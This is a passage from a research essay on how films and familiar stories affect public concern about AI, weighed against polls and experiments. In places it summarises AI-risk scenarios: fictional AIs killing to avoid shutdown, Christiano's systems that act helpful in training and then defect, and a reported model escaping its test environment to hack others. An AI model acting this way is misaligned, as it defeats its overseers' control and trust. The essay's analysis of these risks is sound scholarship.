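| Personal contact | Opinion changes first among users, and depends on how well the system serves them | People who have only heard about the system react about as strongly |
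| Volume of coverage | Heavy coverage raises concern even if it is favourable, and concern falls when coverage does | Coverage raises concern only when it describes something that fits a danger story |
| Prominent people | A warning raises concern without any new system, mainly among people who trust the speaker | A warning has little effect unless it brings a danger story to mind |

Concern in America rose before most people had tried ChatGPT, which favours the story explanation over contact, though explanations based on coverage or warnings also predict that rise. The Nobel Prize of October 2024 would have been a good test of the coverage explanation, because it brought AlphaFold a great deal of admiring news. Mazur's theory implies that this news should have increased opposition to such programs, but no pollster seems to have asked about them.

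Stakes and contact also explain worries about ordinary uses of AI much better than they explain concern about a takeover. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people can't have learned to fear one from experience, and they can't weigh its harms against its benefits as they would for a cancer scan. Yet most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about human survival. The serious alternatives to stories as an explanation for that worry are news coverage and prominent people.

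A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate the effect of the speaker from that of the story. All participants would read the same warning about losing control of AI, attributed to a famous scientist for half of them and to an unknown one for the rest. Within each half, some would also see a reference to a film, much as Young and Carpenter reminded people of killer-robot films before asking about autonomous weapons. If the famous scientist's name raised concern about an AI takeover and the film reference added nothing, that would be the best evidence yet for the sceptics' view.

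## The view that the familiar story makes real danger harder to see or believe

If researchers added a film reference to a warning about AI, they might find that it made readers worry less. Several groups that disagree about much else would expect something like this. Some campaigners complain that people dismiss the idea of an AI takeover because it sounds like a film. Some researchers think films teach people to watch for the wrong danger. Critics of the campaigners say that talk of a takeover distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

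The complaint that films make an AI takeover sound too silly to worry about is hard to reconcile with the complaint that worry about a takeover crowds out other concerns. Someone could still believe both about different audiences, for example that voters laugh at the idea while officials spend too long on it.

### Dismissed as a film

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, nuclear weapons and other threats. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Many British news outlets did the same, according to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with researchers at Cambridge. It attributes this partly to economic pressure, because journalists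 who are short of time, at outlets that are short of advertising income, use pictures that readers already recognise.

In 2021 a podcast host played the journalist Kelsey Piper a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether it was for real. Piper answered that films had damaged work on AI risk, because people imagine robots that hate humanity and come with guns, find that ridiculous, and so find the warning ridiculous too. Critics in the expert debate can make a similar mistake. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report on the debate about superintelligent machines, describes critics who attack film plots as if they were researchers' hypotheses, although most of the researchers explicitly reject the idea of a robot uprising.

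The Future of Life Institute has tried to supply other stories. Its Worldbuilding Competition asked teams to imagine futures with friendly AI, and in one of them a central AI distributes goods fairly. The Institute also helped create the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, which began in 2022 and rewards television scripts about fair uses of AI. The first winning script is about a town where AI serves every resident equally, until a rare murder unsettles it. The Royal Society's report suggests that stories thrive on conflict and that a perfect world where nothing goes wrong is dull, which may explain why even a hopeful script would include a murder.

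Hopeful scripts do little to address Piper's complaint, however, because someone who has enjoyed a series about helpful AI has no new reason to believe a warning about hostile AI. The essay on Three Mile Island recommended nearly the opposite, a film that shows a realistic takeover.

*AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that campaigners should accept the comparison. Its pseudonymous author, skluug, quotes Piper's answer and gives the case for worrying about AI in two steps: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skluug argues that stories about rogue machines are plausible for the same two reasons, so campaigners who deny the resemblance make listeners feel stupid for having understood the point.

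Campaigners usually object that Skynet hates people, whereas a real AI would harm them only because they were in its way. Eden draws this distinction, as did the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2018 interview. But skluug found no hatred in the films' dialogue. In the first film, a character says Skynet chose extermination because it saw all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to switch it off. HAL kills for a similar reason. This reasoning is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and remove obstacles.

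In the essay, skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that Skynet never does anything especially clever. But if a real AI would be cleverer than Skynet, skluug argues, the danger is worse than in *The Terminator* and still much like it. Skluug considers it dishonest to deny the resemblance to sound respectable. The denial may also fail, because people who hear that the risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then hear that machines might exterminate humanity, will wonder what they have misunderstood.

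The essay also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win political support for defending the Earth against asteroids. Ord doubts that campaigners on other risks could repeat this success. People had also seen news of a real comet hitting Jupiter, so these films, like *The China Syndrome*, could be linked to a real event.

skluug seems to be right about the script. But Piper was talking about what people remember, and someone who last saw the film as a teenager may recall a muscular robot with a shotgun but not why Skynet attacked. We can't tell from the dialogue whether the comparison makes such a person more or less worried.

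### Tests of takeover warnings

An experiment could settle whether comparing AI warnings to *The Terminator* lowers concern, but no published one seems to have randomly added or removed a mention of the film in a warning about an AI takeover. (Young and Carpenter's experiment was about autonomous weapons.) The claim therefore rests on testimony from campaigners and journalists, who are likely to remember the interviews that went badly and may never hear from people whom a film helped to persuade.

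A few studies come close to testing this view. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that films give people familiar reference points for a loss of control, but also make an AI takeover seem to belong with superhero villains. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future, came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

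The test shows that takeover warnings are comparatively weak at moving people to act, but it doesn't show that people reject them as fiction. A message can rank last and still make people more worried. Trippenbach and colleagues also offer three explanations unrelated to films: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers outside their experience. They even list a work of fiction, the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, among the successes of past campaigns. They explain this exception by noting that its audience already knew about Hiroshima.

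Focus groups held in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence against Piper's argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second replaced these with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and included an open admission that this sounded like Hollywood. Participants brought up *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but they did not dismiss the danger, and many were horrified.

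Engagious attributes the stronger reaction to the real incident, which most participants hadn't heard of. But the script changed in two ways at once, so the admission about Hollywood may have helped, made no difference, or held back an even stronger reaction. The firm reported no figures and had no control group. The sessions do suggest a more limited version of the dismissal argument, that people treat a film-like danger as fiction when it is only a prediction, but stop once they learn that something similar has happened.

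Even a prediction can persuade newcomers if they hear it at length. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. The survey is weak evidence about the wider public because it had no comparison group and people who attend a talk with that title are unlikely to find the idea laughable.

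### Watching for the wrong danger

Yudkowsky objects to films for a different reason than Piper does. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he reports that when he introduces the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he hears is a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He doesn't think people believe the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But the films come to mind easily, and people treat them like cases from history.

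Familiar stories can mislead people about real danger partly because writers choose events that entertain. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an ending may be more likely than one in which heroes win a long war against robots, but it would be less entertaining.

The other problem is that each specific detail in a story makes the whole less likely. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. Suppose that picking out the future shown in *The Matrix* takes 100 bits. Someone would need about 98 bits to narrow the field to four possibilities, at which point *The Matrix* would deserve serious discussion. A person who begins by asking whether AI will keep us in capsules has skipped nearly all of that narrowing. Even if the answer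 is no, people have discussed armies and who would win, and have left out how many kinds of mind they might build.

Yudkowsky offers no data, but he admits to having made the mistake himself. In a discussion of brain implants, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel whose implants hadn't made him seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character.

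The warning also applies to stories that researchers tell. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contained "wonderful stories" about superintelligence, which made the subject easy to talk about. The scholar added that being easy to describe doesn't make a risk the greatest one.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, describes a danger that is much harder to show in a film. He says things will probably not go wrong in the stereotyped way, with a malicious AI surprising its makers and quickly overpowering humanity. Machine learning works best on goals people can measure, so he expects it to get better at those faster than at what people actually want. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints, and a system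 that learns by trial and error will use whichever works. Companies, investors and lawmakers have the same problem. In his scenario, these systems eventually become too complex for people to correct. People do get richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The second half of Christiano's essay is closer to *The Terminator*. Training may produce systems that seek influence for themselves, because behaving well in training is a good way to get it. They would look helpful until society could no longer recover from their failure, and then stop behaving as intended. The essay by skluug discusses a Vox article that used this scenario, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Vox's wish to get away from the film led it to misread the danger. The article took "influence" to mean persuading people, but Christiano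 replied that he had meant power in general, and that controlling the military was a central example.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, remove the influence-seeking machines as well. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because they earn money, and they earn money because others need their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this connection weakens in several places:

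- Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't.
- Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens, whose labour they no longer need.
- Companies that have grown rich by replacing people spend money on politics and public opinion to keep the process going.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Neither version requires an AI to intend this outcome or rebel.

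This scenario has only one of the five parts of the rogue-machine story, power over vital systems. If the ready-story view is right, the public should therefore hardly worry about it, however likely it is. This prediction is hard to test because people may worry about pieces of the process without having a name for the whole. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% of respondents in a five-country survey were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Respondents described technological change as something that happens to them. That is quite close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, although someone who worries about being replaced at work doesn't necessarily expect humanity to lose control of its governments.

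Some fiction does depict slow dependence on machines. The Royal Society's report mentions E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", in which people rely on a vast system, and worship it, until it fails, but that story is much less famous than *The Terminator*.

A danger without a villain could also be less likely than one with a villain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios without a villain, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold if the loss of power damages the economies and governments that progress depends on. Films may therefore direct attention to the wrong danger, but researchers disagree about which danger is real.

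### Takeover stories and present harms

The Royal Society's report drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. It warned that false fears could overshadow problems that are harder to turn into a good story, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. Policymakers might then over-regulate some things and neglect others. But the report noted that fear of nuclear power had helped make engineers careful about safety, so exaggerated stories can have good effects. It treated the fears as false partly because it thought human-like AI might be decades or centuries away, a forecast that has since become less credible.

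The complaint became more common after ChatGPT appeared. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public weighs risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and asked people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords likewise said that exaggerated concerns about human existence must not distract policymakers, though a Lords committee added that it could not rule out catastrophe.

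If worry about an AI takeover crowds out other worries, people who have just read about a takeover should care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three experiments with paid online participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

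The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for making many comparisons.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Whether AI could cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
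| How likely present harms are | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious present harms would be | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Of the six results for present harms, only the fall of 0.42 in May suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance. It didn't recur in June, in a larger experiment in which each participant rated every statement. In February the headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms too, so worry about one kind of harm may increase worry about the other. The results also count somewhat against the idea that people dismiss takeover warnings, since the headlines made existential harm seem more possible. Headlines that mentioned a film might have a different effect.

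But the questions were fairly crude. Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, as roughly equal to that of present harms such as bias and misinformation. Like the Germans who thought the destruction of humanity was no worse than AI supervising their private lives, they don't seem to have thought very hard about what extinction means.

This kind of experiment also can't show the effect on newspapers, research funders or regulators, which have limited time and money. Although a reader can worry about two things at once, a committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't use that day to discuss biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* raises this reservation and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

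*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument about institutions into steps and questions each one. Critics say, for example, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract money to AI, that wouldn't necessarily mean anyone neglected present harms. AI companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

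Recent politics doesn't seem to show warnings about extinction crowding out present concerns either. In 2026, after those warnings had been in the news for three years, American candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children, and the European Union banned "nudification". Governments might have done more without the warnings, but it is hard to see how anyone could find out. Some of the people most worried about catastrophe have decided to talk about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to win rules that would also reduce more extreme risks. Engagious advises starting with present problems and working up to catastrophe, and it found that participants supported its six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

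## Which stories people have in mind when they think of AI

Piper and skluug disagree about whether *The Terminator* helps or harms a warning about AI, but both assume that people think of the film when they hear such a warning. The ready-story view depends on a similar assumption. If the rogue-machine story makes people worry about AI, many people should have it in mind, and those who do should be more worried than those who don't. The simplest way to check is to ask people what AI makes them think of.

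### The first thing that comes to mind

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults which stories they had in mind when they thought of AI. The survey took place in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. People typed their answers into a text box, and two coders sorted each answer into one or more categories.

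| What came to mind | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Robots | 554 |
| Any danger that fits the Pandora's box frame | 260 |
| – AI taking over or ending the world | 56 |
| – Surveillance | 39 |
| – Job losses | 38 |
| Computers | 245 |
| Any work of science fiction | 203 |
| – *The Terminator* or Skynet | 35 |
| – *I, Robot* | 15 |
| – HAL or *2001* | 10 |
| Any benefit to society | 172 |
| Amazon's Alexa | 45 |

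More people mentioned Alexa than *The Terminator*. The share who had the rogue-machine story in mind depends on which answers are counted. At most 101 people, or about 5%, mentioned a takeover, the Terminator films or HAL. Including everyone who mentioned robots or any work of science fiction raises the maximum to 42%. That figure is too high, because someone who typed "robots" may have been picturing a factory arm, and a few people named friendly characters such as Data from *Star Trek*. But 5% may be too low, since others who typed "robots" were perhaps picturing the Terminator.

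The 13% who used a Pandora's box frame also had several different dangers in mind, as the many-stories view predicts. They outnumbered the 9% who spoke of benefits to society. Yet of the 114 news stories from those months that Brewer and colleagues examined, 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box, so people were evidently not just repeating the news. Their gloomier ideas could have come from fiction, their own reasoning or a general distrust of technology.

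The survey also measured support for AI, though not concern about it, on a scale from 0 to 4, with questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. People who voiced the Pandora's box frame supported AI 0.26 points less than others did, and those who spoke of benefits supported it 0.39 points more. Naming a work of fiction did not predict support. A defender of the ready-story view could reply that this category combines hostile AIs such as Skynet with friendly ones such as Data, and that 35 people are too few to show whether those who thought of *The Terminator* in particular were more hostile to AI. Still, only about 1% of respondents both named a work of fiction and voiced the Pandora's box frame, so most people who named such a work didn't mention a danger.

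### Science-fiction viewers six months later

In September and early October 2020, the team interviewed 1,205 of the same people again. Those who watched a lot of science fiction had become no less supportive of AI than others who had started with the same attitudes, which is evidence against the idea that science fiction makes people hostile to AI. The amount of science fiction people watched predicted a change in their support only in combination with other habits. The table shows the support the statistical model predicts at the second interview, after allowing for people's earlier attitudes and their background.

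| | Seldom watch science fiction | Regularly watch science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follow technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talk about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science-fiction fans who followed technology news became more favourable to AI, while fans who often discussed technology with friends, family or colleagues became much less favourable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly positive news made friendly film robots seem more plausible and hostile ones less so, whereas people prefer to talk about hostile robots because they are more dramatic. This explanation is a guess, because nobody recorded the conversations. Conversation doesn't always lower support for AI, since among people who followed the news closely, those who talked about technology were more supportive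 than those who seldom did (2.70 against 2.36).

These differences look large partly because the table compares extreme groups. Together, the three combinations of habits explained less than one percentage point of the variation in support. The results fit the modest version of the ready-story view, but they provide no evidence that watching such films is enough to turn people against AI.

### Recalling a story and recognising one

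*Scary Robots*, the British survey that tested Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears, asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. But when the survey described the idea of computers becoming more powerful than people, 44% said they had come across it. Asking people to explain AI doesn't invite them to talk about films, so the small number who mentioned fiction is weak evidence of which stories people know.

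The survey also asked people to rate, on scales from 1 to 10, how they felt about each idea and how likely they thought it was. Cave and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" and scores of 8 to 10 as "excited" or "likely".

| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
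| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The rogue-machine story was the third best known of the eight ideas. Forty-five percent of respondents were concerned about it, and 30% thought it likely, compared with 16% who thought it unlikely.

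But the table suggests that people can be concerned about a story that isn't familiar to them. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, yet 51% were concerned about it, more than were concerned about an uprising. Most of those 51% must therefore have been new to the idea or have forgotten hearing it. Some may have known it under another label, because the survey's description of obsolescence also mentioned relationships and socialising, as the researchers admit. That overlap can't explain the result for inhumanity, the fear of becoming more machine than human, which 13% had heard of and 38% were concerned about.

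Only 39% of respondents with lower incomes and fewer qualifications knew the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47% of the rest. Tabloids print many pictures of the Terminator, and Cave and colleagues found the result surprising, presumably because they expected tabloids to reach the first group more. People may learn less of the plot from news pictures than campaigners fear.

### Metaphors after ChatGPT

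Both surveys came before most people had used a chatbot. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, later asked about 1,000 Americans a month for the best metaphor for how AI works. They gathered 11,790 usable metaphors in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Software grouped similar metaphors, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

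The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Some people in the robot group mentioned the Terminator, but others meant something much milder, like a machine that tries to think and has no feelings. Another 4% compared AI to a genie or a fortune-teller, 4% to a child and 1% to a god. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called it a thief, which gives little support to the idea that theft rivals HAL in the public's mind. However, the question was about how AI works, and "thief" better describes what AI companies do. The wording probably also favoured tools over film villains.

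Cheng and colleagues then used language models to score how human-like and how warm each metaphor made AI sound. Over the study, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the average warmth by 41%. Friends, teachers, assistants and robots became more common, while computers and search engines became less common. The more human-like types of metaphor tended to be warmer, and the thief was the only one of the 20 types that was cold on average. If people feared AI more as it came to resemble a character, one would expect the metaphors to have become more sinister as they became more human-like.

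Pew's figure for public concern hardly moved after August 2023, even as Americans' images of AI became friendlier. The two sets of data come from different people, and those who do online studies for money may have taken to chatbots sooner than most. But people can compare AI to a helpful assistant and still worry about it, perhaps because the metaphor describes the program they use today, while their worry is about what comes next.

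### The same films in other countries

Comparing countries is another way to test the ready-story view, because some have their own traditions of robot stories. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. It adapted four of Cave and Dihal's ideas to war. Its version of the uprising described a "malevolent super-intelligence" that overthrows its creators, which is much closer to the rogue-machine story than the British wording was.

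Most people were familiar with all four kinds of story. Dominance, in which people use AI to build smarter weapons, was the best known in every country and the one that people most often said had influenced them. The uprising story came second for influence everywhere except Japan, where it had little. Many respondents, especially Americans, described their worries in their own words as bad people misusing AI or machines malfunctioning. Bode and colleagues conclude that the image of the Terminator may be less influential than people assume. A survey about weapons naturally makes people think of armies, though, so the uprising story might rank higher in a survey about AI in general.

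India has its own stories about rogue machines. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named particular films or other works, especially *Robot* (also called *Enthiran*), its sequel *2.0*, and *Ra.One*. In *Robot*, a scientist's android turns against him. Only 9% of Indians said that none of the four kinds of story had influenced their thinking, compared with 34% of Japanese. Indians seem to know the rogue-machine story as well as anyone but to be less worried, since they were the most positive of the four groups about AI, including military AI.

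Larger surveys show the same mismatch. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on a July 2019 survey that asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings AI brought to mind. Answers counted as "worrying" if they expressed concern or fear, and as "futuristic" if they mentioned robots, science fiction or just the future. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew surveys from the first half of 2025 in 25 countries, including all eight from the earlier survey.

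| Country | "Worrying" answers, 2019 | "Futuristic" answers, 2019 | More concerned than excited, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 21% | 45% |
| Australia | 31% | 22% | 49% |
| France | 31% | 20% | 35% |
| United States | 30% | 19% | 50% |
| Brazil | 21% | 34% | 48% |
| South Korea | 14% | 38% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 19% | 24% |
| India | 9% | 24% | 19% |

In 2019, South Koreans and Brazilians gave the most answers classed as "futuristic". By 2025, Brazil was among the most worried of the 25 countries and South Korea was the least worried. The "futuristic" category is broad, covering both Skynet and a remark that AI is advanced, so these results can't show how people in either country feel about rogue machines. But they suggest that thinking of robots and the future doesn't lead people to any particular attitude.

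The two surveys asked different questions, so their percentages can't be compared, but the order of the countries is still informative. The French were as worried as Americans in 2019 but much less worried than Americans in 2025, while Brazilians moved from the middle of the group almost to the top. Sampling may explain some of this, since the 2019 survey was online and, in poorer countries, reached mainly city-dwellers. If the changes are real, they happened too fast for a national storytelling tradition to explain them.

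Some evidence supports the idea that Hollywood matters. According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons are more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. People in these four countries watch American films in the original language, but they also share news, technology companies and similar kinds of office work, which might also explain their attitudes. In the Pew surveys, Italians (50%) and Greeks (47%) were about as worried as Americans. Britons have presumably seen *The Terminator* about as often as Americans have, but they were considerably less worried (39%).

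### Japan's friendly robots

Many people think Japan is the clearest proof that stories shape fear. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* is a popular version of the argument. Its Japanese author grew up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot child whom the city of Niiza has registered as a resident, and writes that the Japanese have "no fear of our new robot overlords". The essay also attributes the difference to religion and to the West's history of slavery. The MIT Press Reader's *What America Could Learn From Asia’s Robot Revolution* goes further, stating that the apocalyptic story about robots and AI "simply doesn't exist in Asia".

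The Indian films alone refute the stronger claim, and one of the Japanese respondents in Bode and colleagues' survey was scared of an AI running out of control "like in a movie". Japanese views of AI weapons were overwhelmingly negative. Many respondents who gave reasons opposed war in general, which probably has more to do with Japan's history since 1945 than with stories about robots. But Astro Boy also fought for peace, so the cartoon may have encouraged the objection.

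The milder claim, that Japanese people fear AI less than Americans do, has better support. In the 2025 surveys, 28% of Japanese adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans. But Japan's answers were almost identical to Germany's:

| | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
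| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Germany's figure for concern about AI is also low, but the country has no friendly robot character comparable to Japan's Astro Boy. Its most famous film robot, in *Metropolis* (1927), incites workers to wreck the machines that keep their city from flooding. Germany's low figure therefore needs another explanation, which might also account for Japan's. Even in Japan, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

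An earlier comparison also found less difference than the popular argument implies. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho gave university staff in Japan and the United States questionnaires about robots, along with tests that measure associations people may not report. On those tests, both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, and had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots. They concluded that history, religion, economic structure and government policy explain Japan's heavy use of robots better than attitudes do. University staff are not typical of either country, but they have had plenty of exposure to its stories.

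Several other things could make Japan look calmer than it is, or make it calmer for reasons unrelated to fiction:

- *Habits of answering.* Bode and colleagues cite research suggesting that East Asians avoid extreme answers in surveys. More than half of Japanese people and 61% of South Koreans chose Pew's middle option, "equally concerned and excited". Up to 48% of Japanese respondents in Bode and colleagues' survey said they were unsure whether they knew a given kind of story.
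- *Ways of asking.* Pew interviewed people by telephone in Japan and South Korea, face to face in India, and mostly online in the United States. Some people may be less willing to express worry to an interviewer.
- *Familiarity with AI.* In many of the 25 countries, excitement is commoner among those who have heard most about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*. In Japan 53% had heard a lot, the highest share in the survey. But so had 47% of Americans, which makes this a weak explanation for so large a gap.
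- *Trust in government.* In India, where concern is low, 89% trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States 44% do, and in Greece 22%. Trust may reduce worry, or people who like AI may simply be more trusting.

In most of the countries, however, people over 50 are more worried than young adults. The gap is especially wide in Greece, where 59% of the older group and 18% of the younger one are mainly concerned. Japan has one of the world's oldest populations, so one would expect it to be more worried than average. Astro Boy may be part of the reason it isn't. He could also have made people more comfortable with household robots in particular, which Pew's question about AI in daily life doesn't test.

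Worry about AI extends beyond countries where people grew up on Hollywood films. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Vietnam and Nigeria, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). Across the whole group, it ranked ahead of immigration.

### Knowing a film without having seen it

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt an assumption behind all these comparisons, that what people say about a story is a fair guide to whether they know it. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT and half in 2024 and 2025. None studied science or engineering, and 45 didn't like science fiction, but 50 brought it up unprompted. One student who had never seen *The Terminator* said it had influenced them. Another avoided the genre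 but had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and internet jokes.

The students also judged this influence poorly. Eight said that science fiction had not affected them, but seven of them referred to it elsewhere in the interview. This is a problem for surveys like Bode and colleagues', which ask people which stories have influenced them. It also weakens the results on science-fiction viewing in the 2020 American panel. If the plot reaches people through jokes and news pictures, those who seldom watch science fiction know it too, so comparing them with fans can't show its effect.

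Fiction was mentioned by 50 out of 60 students but only 14 out of 622 Britons, mostly because the two studies used different methods. The Britons gave a short definition. The students talked for at least half an hour, and the interviewers asked them to imagine a very negative future with robots and AI, which practically invited them to mention *The Terminator*. About a third of the students used a film title as shorthand, including one who described a bad future only by saying it would be like *The Matrix*. When the interviewers asked for a good future, the students had far fewer films to draw on and mostly described household chores that a robot might do. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

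Brewer and colleagues make a similar point about their own survey. People answering in a single text box give whatever is easiest to recall at that moment, and they may remember an idea without typing it. So the 35 Americans who named *The Terminator* or Skynet are a minimum. A 2016 CBS News poll, cited by Kelley and colleagues, may better show how widely the plot has spread. Only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, and some of them must have known the plot anyway.

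The students knew the plot, but most thought science fiction contained some truth and exaggerated it, and they put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Those interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of using AI, though some felt that a program that could already hold a conversation made the films more plausible. In the 2025 Pew surveys, 33% of Hungarians overall were more concerned than excited about AI, almost exactly the median for the 25 countries.

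If nearly every American adult knew the rogue-machine plot in both 2022 and 2023, knowing it can't explain the rise in concern between those years or the difference between liberals and conservatives. Defenders of the ready-story view have to argue that something brought the plot to mind in 2023 or made people take it more seriously than before.

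## Whether films and images change what people think of AI

Almost everyone knows the plot of *The Terminator*, so researchers can't easily compare people who know it with people who don't. Instead, they can remind some people of it and not others, then see which group thinks worse of AI. They have tried this with pictures, the phrase "killer robots" and questions about films, and one team showed people a whole film about a friendly robot. These experiments deserve more weight than surveys of viewing habits, because people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction differ from everyone else in other ways.

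### Pictures of Skynet and Siri

The largest experiment was part of the March 2020 survey in which Brewer and colleagues asked Americans what AI made them think of. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly gave each of the 1,936 participants one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures, making 16 possible combinations.

The texts were:

- no text beyond a short definition of AI, which everyone read;
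- a progress text, which suggested that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems;
- a Pandora's box text, which warned that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity";
- both the progress text and the Pandora's box text.

The pictures were:

- none;
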